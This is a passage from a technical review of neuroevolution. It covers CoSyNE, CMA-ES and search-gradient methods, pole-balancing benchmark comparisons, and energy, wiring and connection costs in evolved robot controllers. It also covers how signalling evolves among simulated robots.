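Gomez and colleagues kept the structure fixed and went further than ESP by giving each weight its own population. Their method, CoSyNE, stores the weights in a table with one row per connection and one column per network. In each generation, it tests every network, breeds the best quarter by crossover and mutation, and replaces the least fit weights with the offspring. It then shuffles each row separately, leaving the new offspring in place, so most weights end up in a different network.

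For example, let three networks have the weights (2, −1, 4), (5, 0, −3) and (1, 6, 2). After shuffling, one of the new networks might be (5, −1, 2). If 5 was a good value for the first connection but its original network performed badly because of the −3, the search can now test the 5 with other weights. An ordinary genetic algorithm would probably have discarded the 5 along with its network. Shuffling also keeps the population varied for longer. In a test with 128 numbers per candidate, the search converged more slowly when Gomez and colleagues split the candidates into 8 separately evolving parts, and even more slowly with 64.

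But shuffling also breaks up good combinations of weights. Gomez and colleagues considered shuffling weights from poor networks more often than those from good ones, but found that shuffling everything except the offspring worked well. Their networks had only one hidden unit, though, and they warn that shuffling this much could become a problem in large networks.

### CMA-ES: adapting the shape of the noise

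The covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, or CMA-ES, was developed by Nikolaus Hansen and Andreas Ostermeier for continuous optimisation in general. It works with a single Gaussian distribution over weight vectors, which has a mean m, a step size σ and a covariance matrix C that sets its shape. Each generation draws candidates

x = m + σz, with z from N(0, C),

runs them and ranks them. The new mean is a weighted average of the best μ candidates, typically with weights proportional to ln(μ + 1) − ln(i) for the candidate in place i. With three parents the weights are 59%, 29% and 12%. Because only the ranking matters, a candidate that scores 1,000 has no more influence than one that scores 901 if the runner-up scores 900.

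The algorithm sets σ using a running record of the mean's recent moves. It increases σ when the moves point in similar directions, and so add up to a longer path than random moves would, and decreases σ when they largely cancel out.

The covariance matrix handles weights that have to change together. Suppose raising two weights together ruins a policy, while raising one and lowering the other improves it. The best candidates then tend to have steps such as z = (1, −0.9). CMA-ES mixes a small share of the matrix zzᵀ into C, here

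[1, −0.9; −0.9, 0.81],

and the negative entries make later draws more likely to move the two weights in opposite directions. It also adds a similar matrix built from the recent path of the mean. Igel (2003), in *Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning Using Evolution Strategies*, expected this to help because the weights of a network usually depend strongly on one another. *Integer Natural Evolution Strategies* (2026) still counts CMA-ES as the state of the art among evolution strategies for continuous problems.

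Igel's first trials on the two-pole task without speed inputs often failed. He used the fitness function from Gruau's group, but a solution also had to balance the poles from at least 200 of 625 other starting positions. The fitness function did not reward balancing from these positions, so after the search found networks that did well from the standard start, the step size σ shrank and the search settled around networks that failed the extra test. After Igel set a lower limit on σ, all 50 runs with three hidden units succeeded.

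### The comparisons

Gomez and colleagues compared many methods on four versions of the task. In *Neuroevolution strategies for episodic reinforcement learning*, Heidrich-Meisner and Igel (2009) repeated the tests with a newer version of CMA-ES. The table gives the average number of evaluations. The CMA-ES figures come from the later paper and the rest from Gomez and colleagues.

| Method | One pole, speeds given | One pole, speeds hidden | Two poles, speeds given | Two poles, speeds hidden |
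|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 199 | 8,557 | 474,329 | 415,209 |
| Q-learning (value-based) | 2,056 | 11,331 | 10,582 | unsolved |
| Sarsa (value-based) | 540 | 13,562 | unsolved | unsolved |
| Recurrent policy gradient | 863 | 1,893 | 4,981 | 5,649 |
| Ordinary genetic algorithm | 352 | 724 | 22,100 | 76,906 |
| ESP | 289 | 589 | 3,800 | 7,374 |
| NEAT | 743 | 1,523 | 3,600 | – |
| CoSyNE | 98 | 127 | 954 | 1,249 |
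| CMA-ES | 91 | 192 | 585 | 860 |

Random guessing quickly solves the one-pole task when the controller receives the speeds as inputs, so that task is a poor test of learning. Hiding the speeds hurt the value-based methods far more than most of the evolutionary ones. For one pole, Gomez and colleagues had to give Q-learning and Sarsa the previous observation and action as extra inputs, and even then Sarsa succeeded in only 29 of 50 runs. For two poles, no value-based method made noticeable progress in about 12 hours of computation.

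When the controller could observe the speeds, Q-learning needed fewer attempts at the two-pole task than the ordinary genetic algorithm but took about twice as much computing time. The policy gradient method with a recurrent network also learned the hardest version, in fewer attempts than ESP. However, its runs counted as successes after 10,000 steps, while the other methods had to reach 100,000, so the results are not directly comparable. They still suggest that gradient methods could cope with hidden state, and that the main obstacle was predicting values without a memory.

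The published number of evaluations fell steeply under the fitness function from Gruau's group. Gruau's own method took 840,000 evaluations in 1996. In 2002 Stanley and Miikkulainen reported 33,184 for NEAT and 169,466 for ESP, and in 2003 Igel reported 6,061 for CMA-ES. By 2009 CoSyNE had reached 3,416 and CMA-ES 1,141. Part of this drop comes from an easier success criterion, because the last two figures don't require passing the test from 625 starting positions. Part also comes from settings, since ESP's 169,466 includes an average of about four restarts per solution, and Stanley and Miikkulainen found that ESP was about as fast as NEAT without restarts.

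The best CMA-ES results also depend on the designer leaving out the bias, a constant input that many networks include so that a unit can respond even when all its other inputs are zero. Pole balancing is symmetric between left and right, so a bias only makes the search harder. With a bias, CMA-ES needed 3,432 evaluations instead of 1,141 and no longer beat CoSyNE.

Heidrich-Meisner and Igel considered pole balancing too simple, since networks with one or two hidden units did best and evolving the structure brought no real benefit. They also noted that the reward carries no useful information until the episode ends, which puts methods that learn during an episode at a disadvantage. Their *Evolution Strategies for Direct Policy Search* made a closer comparison with gradients by using the same linear policies for both methods on the two-pole task, and found CMA-ES much more robust than a leading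 policy gradient method.

### Estimating a gradient from scores alone

Other researchers derived their updates directly from the smoothed objective J(θ) = E[F(θ + σε)]. Write x = θ + σε for a perturbed weight vector. Its probability density p(x; θ) is proportional to exp(−|x − θ|²/(2σ²)), and

J(θ) = ∫ F(x) p(x; θ) dx.

As in the policy gradient, θ appears only in the probability, so the same identity, ∇p = p · ∇log p, gives

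∇J(θ) = E[ F(x) ∇log p(x; θ) ] = E[ F(x) (x − θ)/σ² ].

Since x − θ = σε, this becomes

∇J(θ) = (1/σ) E[ F(θ + σε) ε ].

The search tries random perturbations, multiplies each by the score it received, and averages the results. *Natural Evolution Strategies* (2011) calls this the search gradient and derives updates for the distribution's other parameters, such as σ, in the same way.

"Natural" in the name refers to a correction for the factor 1/σ, which makes the steps larger and noisier as the distribution narrows. The method multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly a change in the parameters alters the distribution. For the mean of a Gaussian with a fixed σ, this multiplies the gradient by σ², so the step becomes σE[Fε] and shrinks as σ does. *Integer Natural Evolution Strategies* extends the approach to integers.

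Sehnke, Osendorfer and colleagues (2010), in *Parameter-exploring Policy Gradients*, arrived at the same estimator from reinforcement learning, with noise in the weights instead of the actions. They also tested each perturbation together with its opposite, which gives the estimate

(1/2σ) · [F(θ + σε) − F(θ − σε)] · ε,

averaged over the pairs.

The agent from the first section, which pays 0.2 to send a message whenever a reading of 0.6 exceeds its threshold, shows how this works. Its threshold is 0.5 and σ is 0.1. Take two pairs of noise values, ±1.2 and ±0.5:

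| ε | Threshold | Message sent? | F | F · ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1.2 | 0.62 | no | 0 | 0 |
| −1.2 | 0.38 | yes | −0.2 | +0.24 |
| +0.5 | 0.55 | yes | −0.2 | −0.10 |
| −0.5 | 0.45 | yes | −0.2 | +0.10 |

The message incurs a cost of 0.2 in three of the four runs. The last column averages 0.06, and dividing by σ gives an estimated slope of 0.6, while the exact slope is 0.484. A step size of 0.1 raises the threshold to 0.56. With the same four noise values, the next estimate is 0.85, which raises the threshold to 0.645, and the agent stops sending messages.

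Estimates from four runs are usually less accurate than this. A pair is informative only if its noise value is larger than 1 in absolute value, because otherwise both runs send the message. With two random pairs, the estimate is exactly zero 47% of the time, and its standard deviation is 0.53, which is larger than the slope. With 200 pairs, the standard deviation drops to about 0.05.

Pairing matters even more when most of the return does not depend on the weights. Suppose the agent also earned a constant 10 in every episode. Pairing would cancel this constant, but without pairing, each run would add an extra 10ε/σ, or 100ε, to the estimate, and that noise would hide a slope of 0.484.

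Sehnke and colleagues tested their method on simulated control tasks. In one, a ship received a reward equal to its speed while it was within five degrees of its course and nothing otherwise, so the reward jumped sharply at the boundary. Their method solved this easily. Pairing made it faster, and using two unpaired runs per update did not help as much. On a task where a cube made of springs had to walk, the method clearly beat both a standard policy gradient and an evolution strategy. When a two-legged robot had to stay upright while heavy weights hit it, the policy gradient learned faster at first, but the new method overtook it after about 500 episodes.

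### Too many weights for a full covariance matrix

Sehnke and colleagues left CMA-ES out of these comparisons because their largest controller had more than 1,000 weights, and they judged the memory and computation prohibitive. CMA-ES uses a covariance matrix with n(n + 1)/2 different entries for n weights, which means 55 entries for 10 weights and 500,500 for 1,000.

Learning the matrix's half a million numbers takes a very long time, although storing them takes only a few megabytes. In Heidrich-Meisner and Igel's version, each generation replaces a fraction 2/(n + √2)² of the matrix, where n is the number of weights. Their best networks for balancing two poles without speed inputs had 10 weights, so the matrix could adapt in roughly 65 generations of 10 candidates, or 650 episodes. For 1,000 weights, the same formula gives about 500,000 generations, or 12 million episodes with the default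 of 24 candidates.

Sehnke and colleagues avoided storing a full covariance matrix by keeping a separate σ for each weight. This needs only n numbers but can't represent weights that have to change together. The evolution strategies that later trained deep networks with millions of weights also avoided using a full matrix.

The other way is to search over a short description from which a program calculates all the weights. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) connects this idea to Levin's preference for short programs. An early example, Gruau's cellular encoding (1993), evolved programs that build a network by repeated cell division, so one instruction could shape many parts of the network. HyperNEAT, which *Behaviour Distillation* (2024) describes as a well-known example, evolves a small network that generates the weights of a larger one. The small network receives the positions of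 two units and outputs the weight between them, so the larger network can grow without enlarging the search space.

A third encoding borrows from image compression. It describes a table of weights as a sum of cosine waves and evolves only the size of each wave. For a row of four weights and two waves, leaving out scaling constants, the formula is

wⱼ = g₀ + g₁ cos(π(2j + 1)/8), for j = 0, 1, 2, 3.

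With g₀ = 0.5 and g₁ = 1, the weights are 1.42, 0.88, 0.12 and −0.42. Two numbers could fill a row of 400 weights in the same way if neighbouring weights should have similar values, but they can't produce a row that alternates between 1 and −1. *Training and Generating Neural Networks in Compressed Weight Space* (2021) describes the full version, which places the evolved numbers in one corner of an otherwise empty table and converts the table into weights. This is usually done separately for each layer or other block of weights.

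*A Frequency-Domain Encoding for Neuroevolution* (2012) tested its encoding on a simulated octopus arm controlled by a network with 3,680 weights. Evolving 160 numbers converged 60% faster than searching over the weights directly. Evolving 20 reached a fitness of 0.75 in 455 evaluations, more than 11 times faster, but evolving 10 did worse than direct search. A full covariance matrix for 20 numbers has 210 different entries, compared with 6.8 million for all the weights.

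The gain from compression depends on whether the encoding suits the task. For a smaller network of 728 weights, searching the weights directly was still efficient, and a different arrangement of the waves needed almost as many numbers as there were weights. Stanley and Miikkulainen had chosen to list every connection in NEAT partly because indirect descriptions can bias the search in ways that are hard to predict. Compression also doesn't reduce the number of connections, so a network described by 20 numbers still has all 3,680 of them.

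## From the 1990s on: energy, wiring and computation as costs

On a physical robot, every connection in a neural network takes some energy to compute, and moving the body usually takes much more. Designers can account for this energy in fitness by ending the episode when a battery runs out, subtracting a penalty for each joule, dividing energy by distance, or treating low energy use as a separate objective. Each choice rewards different behaviour, and some can reward a robot for not moving at all.

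### A battery that ends the episode

In *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot*, Floreano and Mondada used a genetic algorithm to set the weights of a small recurrent network that drove a wheeled robot 55 millimetres across. The robot moved around a 40 by 45 centimetre arena with a tower of lamps in one corner, above a black patch of floor that acted as the charger. A full battery lasted 50 time steps, or about 20 seconds, and recharged instantly when the robot reached the patch. The experimenters simulated the battery because the robot's real one, which ran for 40 minutes and took 30 to recharge, would have lengthened the experiment from 10 days to about six years.

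At each step the robot earned

V(1 − i),

where V is the speed of the wheels and i is the reading of the most active proximity sensor, both between 0 and 1. This formula rewards fast driving away from walls and contains no term for the charger. The robot even earned nothing while it was on the black patch. But a robot that never recharged could earn points for only 50 steps, while one that kept returning in time could continue up to the limit of 150. Recharging could therefore almost triple its fitness, and the evolved robots learned to find the patch and return to it periodically. Their route depended on where they were and how much charge they had left.

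This battery acted as a time limit. It lost the same amount of charge at every step, however fast the wheels turned, so driving slowly saved none. A battery encourages energy-efficient movement only if it drains faster when the robot draws more power.

### A price per joule, or a ratio

Suppose a 5 kg robot has two gaits. In one trial, gait A covers 10 metres using 400 joules, while gait B covers 6 metres using 180 joules. The designer can score each gait by subtracting a penalty for each joule from the distance, or by using the cost of transport. The robot weighs about 49 newtons, so gait A's cost of transport is 400 joules/(49 newtons × 10 metres) = 0.82.

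| | Gait A | Gait B | Standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness at 0.01 per joule | 6 | 4.2 | 0 |
| Fitness at 0.02 per joule | 2 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Fitness at 0.04 per joule | −6 | −1.2 | 0 |
| Cost of transport (lower is better) | 0.82 | 0.61 | undefined |

Gait A scores higher than gait B at an energy penalty of 0.01 per joule, and gait B scores higher at 0.02. The ranking changes at about 0.018, where the penalty for gait A's 220 extra joules cancels the benefit of its 4 extra metres. Above 0.033, both gaits score below zero, so a robot that locks its joints and uses no energy scores higher than either.

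Standing still can also win when the energy penalty is low, because the first candidates in a search are usually much worse than either gait. A random policy might thrash, use 300 joules and move half a metre. With a penalty of 0.01 per joule, it scores −2.5, again worse than standing still. If motionless robots fill the population this early, the search may never reach gait A. One remedy is to start with no penalty and raise it once the robots can walk.

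With cost of transport, the designer doesn't have to choose how heavily to weigh energy against distance, but the ratio does not measure how far the robot gets. A robot that uses 1 joule to tip itself over and lands 0.3 metres ahead has a cost of transport of 0.07, far better than either gait. For a robot that stands still without using energy, the ratio is zero divided by zero, so its rank depends on how the programmer handles that case.

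A minimum performance rule excludes such candidates. If every robot has to cover at least 5 metres, gait B wins on cost of transport, but if the minimum is 8 metres, only gait A qualifies. If no early candidate can meet the minimum, selection has no basis for choosing among them unless it ranks them by distance.

Howard, Lowe and Geles (2020), in *Diversity-based Design Assist for Large Legged Robots*, combined a ratio, cost of transport, with a minimum speed. They evolved simulated walking machines about 2 metres tall, with two to six legs on each side. The search replaced any design slower than 1 metre per second with a new random one, and scored the others by the reciprocal of their cost of transport in a five-second trial. It used MAP-Elites, an algorithm that sorts candidates into cells by features such as leg length and mass and keeps the best one in each cell.

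A body and its gait have to suit each other, so it is hard to improve both at once. Howard and colleagues ran a short (1+1) evolution strategy on the gait of each new body. The best fitness was 38% higher than with one fixed gait for all bodies, but the search took about 20 times as much computation. Mutating the gait along with the body gave no improvement over the fixed gait.

One design that Howard and colleagues show had a low body and moved like a pond skater, an insect that glides over water. It used little energy but put high stress on its structure, and they suggest it might only be useful on ice. Neither the fitness function nor the speed rule covered structural stress. The energy formula added up torque times rotation speed over all joints, so a joint that held up a load without turning used no energy in the simulation, although an electric motor usually draws current to hold a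 load.

### Pareto selection

Pareto selection compares gaits on distance and energy separately instead of combining the two into one number. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. For example, gait B dominates a gait that covers 5 metres for 200 joules if B goes further on less energy. Gaits A and B don't dominate each other if one goes further and the other uses less energy. Of these three gaits, A and B then stay on the Pareto front, and the designer can choose between them after the search.

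A robot that stands still is also on the Pareto front, since no other robot uses less energy. But it can't displace the robots that walk, as it could if selection used a single score with a heavy penalty on energy. Multi-objective selection methods usually also favour candidates that are far from others on the front, so hundreds of motionless robots would gain little from being there.

*Evolving soft locomotion in aquatic and terrestrial environments* (Corucci, Cheney and colleagues, 2017) used Pareto selection on simulated soft robots built from small cubes. Each cube was either passive or actuated, and the actuated cubes expanded and contracted in a regular rhythm. The three objectives were to travel far, use few cubes, and have a small share of actuated cubes. That share served as the measure of energy. Like a count of connections, it is a cost on structure, which a policy gradient could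 not reduce.

Corucci and colleagues repeated the search with five materials, the stiffest 10,000 times stiffer than the softest. On land, stiffer robots generally travelled further and had a smaller share of actuated cubes. The softest robots collapsed under their own weight and hardly moved. Because they were all about equally bad at travelling, selection could still act on the other two objectives. The researchers warn that such robots might collect passive material and then look energy-efficient. For example, adding 60 passive cubes to a robot with 20 actuated cubes out of 40 reduces the actuated share from 50% to 20% without saving any energy.

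In water, the softest robots swam fastest and the stiffest had the smallest share of actuated cubes, but a material of medium stiffness gave the best trade-offs between speed and actuation. The average energy use of a population is therefore a poor guide to efficiency. Corucci and colleagues point out that one has to compare the energy robots need for the same performance.

Pareto selection also works on neural network weights. Liang, Sun and Jiang (2024), in *GPU-accelerated Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Using Tensorized RVEA*, evolved policies with 178 to 390 weights for simulated robots. In three of their four tasks, one objective was forward movement and another was control cost, a penalty for large motor commands. Their method divides the space of possible scores into directions, such as fast movement with large commands or slow movement with small ones, and keeps the best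 candidate in each. With populations of 10,000, it found better fronts than random search and NSGA-II, a standard Pareto method, on all four tasks. But keeping a front doesn't guarantee an effective search. On two of the tasks with a control cost, NSGA-II did worse than random search by a common measure of how much of the range of trade-offs a front covers.

Such a front consists of many separate networks. *Evolving Multi-Objective Neural Network Controllers for Robot Swarms* (Mason and Hauert, 2023) instead evolved a single network that takes the importance of each objective as an input. The two objectives were speed and closeness to the centre of an arena, but the same design could let a robot use less energy as its battery runs down.

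### Self-delimiting networks

A conventional neural network uses every connection at every step, even if most have no effect on the task. In *Self-Delimiting Neural Networks*, Schmidhuber (2012) proposed networks that use only some of their connections in any one run, with a penalty for each use.

A neuron in these networks typically outputs 1 if its total input is at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise. If the output is 0, the computer can skip all of that neuron's outgoing connections. With a smooth function such as 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), the output is never exactly zero, so the computer could not skip any. Schmidhuber also describes groups of neurons in which only the one with the strongest input becomes active, which keeps activity even lower. In his example of a network with a billion neurons and a thousand outgoing connections from each, a run might activate only a tiny fraction of the neurons, and the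 rest would take no computing time.

A run starts at the input neurons. At each step, the active neurons pass signals along their outgoing connections, and the neurons that receive enough input become active next. The run ends when a special halt neuron switches on or a time limit expires. How long the run lasts and how many connections it uses therefore depend on the weights and the inputs, which is why the networks are called self-delimiting. The weights of the connections used in a run act as its program.

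Each connection has a fixed cost for each use. The total cost of a run is

Σ cost · n,

where n is the number of times the run used a connection, and the sum covers all connections. The designer can add this total to the objective as a quantity to minimise. This total has no slope, but direct search can compare the totals of different networks. It can also save effort by changing only weights that a run has used, since changing any other weight would have no effect on that run.

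Alternatively, the total cost can count towards the time limit in a version of Levin's search, which gives more time to programs with a higher prior probability. In round i, the search allows each program a total cost of at most

2ⁱ · Π P(w),

where Π P(w) is the product of the prior probabilities of all the weights the program uses. The search chooses a weight only when a signal first reaches its connection, so it spends no time on weights that a run never uses.

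The two uses of the total cost can favour different networks. Suppose each weight has four equally likely values, and two networks solve the same task. The direct network uses two short connections ten times each, at a cost of 1 per use, and one long connection twice, at a cost of 6 per use, for a total of 10 + 10 + 12 = 32. The relay network replaces the long connection with two short ones that meet at an extra neuron, and uses each of them twice. Its total cost is 10 + 10 + 2 + 2 = 24, so it scores higher if the objective subtracts the total.

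Levin's search finds the direct network first. Its three weights have a combined probability of 1/64, so 2ⁱ must reach 32 × 64 = 2,048, which happens in round 11. The relay network has four weights with a combined probability of 1/256, so 2ⁱ must reach 24 × 256 = 6,144, which happens in round 13. The time limit therefore penalizes each additional connection as well as each use. In this example, adding one connection delays a network as much as multiplying its running cost by four.

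Schmidhuber suggested using the length of the wire as the cost of a connection. He expected future computers to consist of many processors arranged in three dimensions, where communication over long wires would take more resources and every active processor would use energy and need cooling. A search that penalizes wire length would tend to find networks that use nearby neurons to solve each part of a task. This penalty is similar to one on messages between agents, except that the wire connects neurons within the same network.

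Subtracting the total from the objective carries the same risk as penalizing each joule, because a network that halts immediately incurs almost no penalty. Levin's search avoids this by stopping only when a program has solved the task. Schmidhuber mentions tests in progress, but the 2012 report contains no experiments, so it gives no evidence on how large a task such a search could handle.

### Connection costs and modularity

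Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, tested a simpler cost, which applies to every connection in a network whether or not the network uses it. They wanted to know why brains and other biological networks are modular, with many connections within clusters and few between them. They suspected that modularity might begin as a side effect of saving on wiring, rather than because modules make it easier to adapt to new environments, as one explanation held.

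Their networks received the eight pixels of an artificial retina, four on the left and four on the right. Certain patterns on each side counted as objects, and the network had to report whether there was an object on both sides. Performance was the share of correct answers over all 256 possible images. *Guiding Neuroevolution with Structural Objectives* (Ellefsen, Huizinga and Torresen, 2019), which repeated the set-up, reports that each weight could only be −2, −1, 1 or 2 and that the neurons behaved almost like hard thresholds. Gradient descent would therefore have had trouble with these networks even without a connection cost.

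Half of the experiments selected networks for performance alone, and the other half used a Pareto method with connection cost as a second objective. This cost was the sum of the squared lengths of all connections, with the neurons placed to minimize that sum. To give performance more influence, the method used connection cost only 25% of the time. Clune and colleagues compared 50 runs of each kind after 25,000 generations. In separate tests, they counted how many generations networks that already answered perfectly needed to adapt when the question changed from "on both sides" to "on either side", or the reverse.

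| | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Modularity | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Generations to adapt from "both" to "either" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "either" to "both" | 222.5 | 12 |

The modularity score compares the number of connections inside modules with the number expected in a random network that has equally many connections.

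The networks with a connection cost gave more correct answers, even though they had to meet an additional demand. Clune and colleagues give two likely reasons. A smaller network has fewer weights to set, and a mutation in one module usually leaves the others unaffected. They also mapped the best networks at each combination of cost and modularity. Perfect networks existed at both high and low modularity, so there was no reason for selection on performance alone to favour the modular ones. However, the perfect networks with the lowest connection costs were all highly modular.

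Several control experiments support this explanation. Using a random number as the second objective did not bring the same gains, so the benefit did not come merely from having two objectives. Counting connections instead of measuring their length gave similar results. Modularity also rose when the experimenters shuffled the positions of the inputs, which removed the advantage of having the left pixels close together.

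In *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (2015), Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues reported that a connection cost also leads to hierarchical networks, in which modules contain smaller modules. *The elements of flexibility for task-performing systems* (2022) cites a study of communication networks on computer chips in which giving cost more weight produced more modular designs.

A connection cost helps most when the task consists of separate parts. On a version of the retina task that required information from all eight pixels at once, Clune and colleagues found that the cost still increased modularity, but less. Ellefsen and colleagues compared other structural objectives and found that rewarding a division suggested by the user worked well on the retina task, where the correct division is obvious. For a walking robot, where the correct division isn't obvious, rewarding the population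 for trying many different divisions worked better. That objective even helped on a task with no separate parts.

### Charging a learning agent for the size of its network

In *Energy Costs and Neural Complexity Evolution in Changing Environments*, Heesom-Green, Shock and Nitschke (2025) made larger networks use more energy throughout an agent's life. They evolved the networks' structure with NEAT and trained each agent during its lifetime with PPO, a policy gradient method.

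The agents looked for food on a grid of 20 by 20 squares. Eating an edible item earned 1 point and eating a poisonous one lost 1 point, and the agent could tell them apart only by colour. An episode had 100 steps and up to four seasons, each with different colours for edible and poisonous items. At each step, the agent also lost

0.01 · N/254,

where N is the number of connections plus the number of neurons other than inputs. Every network started with N = 254 and therefore lost 1 point per episode. A network of twice that size lost 2 points, so it had to find one more item of food per episode to make up for its extra size. In the control experiments, every agent lost 0.01 per step regardless of size.

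PPO trained each of the 150 agents in a generation for 1,000 episodes, and an agent's fitness was its average score over another 100. The 15 best agents became parents. Their offspring inherited the structure, initial weights and learning-algorithm settings, but not the changes that PPO had made to the weights. One run of 400 generations needed roughly 6 billion training steps.

Only evolution could reduce the penalty for network size. The penalty stays constant during an agent's lifetime, so it drops out of the policy gradient, but it varies between agents with networks of different sizes, and selection acts on that variation.

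With the charge, smaller networks evolved in all four environments, but the agents' net food intake showed no statistically significant change. There were 20 runs of each kind, so the study could have missed a small loss in performance. The number of seasons affected network size only when the charge applied, with four seasons producing smaller networks than one or two. Heesom-Green and colleagues attribute this to agents in the more changeable environments finding less food to support a larger network.

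The charge did not lead to better-organised networks, as measured by a score that is high when a network balances separate modules with short paths between its parts. The score was lower with the charge in three of the four environments. Networks of the same size scored similarly in runs with random fitness values, so the organisation was probably a by-product of size. Unlike the retina task, finding food on this grid has no obvious division into parts that a modular network could exploit.

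Heesom-Green and colleagues chose not to let agents die when they ran out of energy, so that the agents' abilities could be compared fairly. In an earlier study by Hallauer and Nitschke, agents with energy costs had shorter lives and therefore less time to score points than agents without such costs. The same problem can affect any experiment with a battery like Floreano and Mondada's.

### Torque penalties and the policy gradient

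Most walking robots trained by gradient-based reinforcement learning save energy through a penalty at every time step. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022), in *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, trained a four-legged robot with PPO and subtracted a multiple of the squared torque in its joints from the reward. Squared torque is proportional to the heat lost in the motors, so unlike torque times speed, it also penalizes holding up a load without moving. Training took about an hour with 4,096 simulated robots running in parallel.

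Most earlier controllers had learned to follow a commanded speed, which tends to produce a trot. Rudin and colleagues instead rewarded the robot for being at a target during the last second of a six-second episode. The robot could then take any path and use any gait, and the penalties no longer conflicted with holding a constant speed. At low speeds, its squared torque per metre was lower than that of a robot trained to follow a commanded speed, but at high speeds the two differed little.

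However, the robot learned to stand still for most of the episode and then run to the target at the last moment, because the discount factor makes later penalties count for less. Suppose steady walking incurs a penalty of 1 per step for 250 steps, while waiting 150 steps and then running incurs 4 per step for the remaining 100. The total penalty is 250 for walking and 400 for running. With a discount of 0.99 per step from the start of the episode, the totals become 92 and 56, so the wasteful behaviour scores better. Rudin and colleagues solved this by also penalising the robot for standing still far from the target. An evolutionary search that adds up energy over the whole episode without discounting would not create this incentive.

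Choosing the right gait also saves energy. Kotecha, Nair and Kolathaya (2025), in *Real-Time Gait Adaptation for Quadrupeds using Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, note that reinforcement learning often settles on a single gait, although the most efficient one depends on speed. In their simulations, a trot's cost of transport stayed nearly constant between 0.5 and 1.5 metres per second, while pronking, in which all four legs push off together, became more efficient at higher speeds.

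One system combines a policy trained with PPO for many gaits with a planner that chooses among them while the robot walks. The planner generates 500 random variations of the next six actions and gaits, predicts their results with a learned model, and moves its search distribution towards the 60 best. It repeats this six times before each action. The planner thus searches directly over a very short horizon, using a score that includes an energy penalty at each step. The system reduced average energy use by up to 36.48% compared with the baselines. Because it combines a gradient-trained policy with direct search, the result doesn't show that either would achieve the same saving alone.

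A per-step penalty is usually enough when the robot's body and network are fixed and energy use adds up over time. It also works for cost of transport if the robot has to keep a given speed, because the distance is then fixed, so using less energy lowers the cost of transport. The designer still has to find a suitable weight for the penalty, and changing it usually requires retraining. However, a torque penalty will not lead PPO to remove a leg, an actuated cube or a connection.

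## From the 1990s on: messages between agents as a cost

A team of robots can often do better by sharing what its members see, but every message uses energy and takes up part of a radio channel. The number of messages is a count with no usable gradient, like the wire length that Schmidhuber proposed penalizing inside a network. Messages add a further difficulty because their value depends on how another agent reacts to them.

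### Why communication is hard to learn

Cambier, Miletitch and colleagues (2020), in *Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics*, describe the main challenge as finding a signal and a response to it at the same time. Either one may be useless or harmful without the other, so selection can easily remove it.

For example, suppose one robot signals with probability p when it finds food, and another responds to the signal with probability q. A signal that gets a response is worth 1 to the team, and every signal costs 0.2. The expected score is

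pq − 0.2p.

The score's slope with respect to p is q − 0.2, so signalling more often raises the score only if the other robot responds more than a fifth of the time. The slope with respect to q is p, so responding more often raises the score only if there are signals. When both probabilities follow their slopes at the same rate from p = 0.1, the robots learn to communicate if q starts at 0.15, because responses become common before the signals die out. If q starts at 0.05, p reaches zero before q reaches 0.2, and learning stops. Direct search with small mutations has the same problem, because from p = q = 0 a mutation improves the score only if it raises p above zero and q above 0.2 together.

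*On The Evolutionary Origin of Symbolic Communication* shows this delay in a simulation that evolved the equations controlling a population of robots on an island. The robots could hear their neighbours from the start, but their equations did not include the incoming signal at first, so sending one had no benefit. The robots began to communicate only after about 5 million time steps, with signals that closely tracked their latitude, and their reproduction rate jumped.

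A cost on messages makes it harder for agents to start communicating. In *Mind model seems necessary for the emergence of communication*, agents trained by policy gradient were less likely to learn to communicate as the cost rose. Most agents that predicted each other's behaviour learned to communicate even when the cost was high. A simpler remedy is to remove the cost at first. *Over-communicate no more* (2022) did this with value-based agents and then raised the cost in stages, so that the agents could develop a working code before they had to limit their messages. In the example above, removing the cost of 0.2 makes the slope for p equal to q, which is never negative.

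### Robots between food and poison

A signal may also benefit agents other than the sender. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (2007), Floreano, Mitri and colleagues studied this with simulated colonies of ten robots in a three-metre square arena. A food source and a poison source both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only at very close range. Every 50 milliseconds, a robot gained a point if it was at the food and lost one if it was at the poison. Each robot could also switch on a blue light that the others could see.

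Robots received no penalty for turning on the blue light, but they could lose food by attracting others to it, because only eight of the ten could feed at once and they sometimes pushed each other away. A genetic algorithm set the 30 weights of each robot's network. One of the network's outputs controlled the light, turning it on whenever the output was above zero. Floreano and colleagues ran four versions of the experiment. Colonies had either ten identical robots or ten unrelated ones, and selection picked either the best individuals or all the robots from the best colonies. In each version, 20 populations of 100 colonies evolved for 500 generations.

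In three of the four versions, colonies with blue lights found food more efficiently than colonies whose lights were disabled. The exception was colonies of unrelated robots selected as individuals, which evolved to switch on their lights far from the food and did worse than colonies without lights. Most of these populations were still attracted to blue light, although it was now misleading, but the attraction weakened over the last 200 generations. Floreano and colleagues suggest that robots at first flashed at random, so there was more blue light where they crowded around the food, and approaching the light helped others find it. They suggest that flashing elsewhere then reduced competition for the food.

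Hamilton's rule from evolutionary biology explains the effect of relatedness. It holds that a costly act of help spreads if

r · b > c,

where r is the relatedness between helper and receiver, b the benefit to the receiver and c the cost to the helper. Suppose a light at the food costs its owner 2 points through crowding and brings the other nine robots 5 points in total. Among identical robots r is 1, and 5 is more than 2, so the light spreads. Among unrelated robots r is 0 and it doesn't. If selection picks whole colonies, only the net gain of 3 points matters, and the light spreads even among unrelated robots. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* describes a separate experiment, in which robots pushed food tokens to a nest, that confirmed the rule quantitatively.

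Even with identical robots and selection of whole colonies, the search didn't always find the best signalling code. In 12 of the 20 populations, the robots signalled at the food and approached blue light, scoring 260 on average. In the other eight, they signalled at the poison and averaged 197. No population switched codes during the last 200 generations, because changing either the signal or the response alone would have stopped the system from working.

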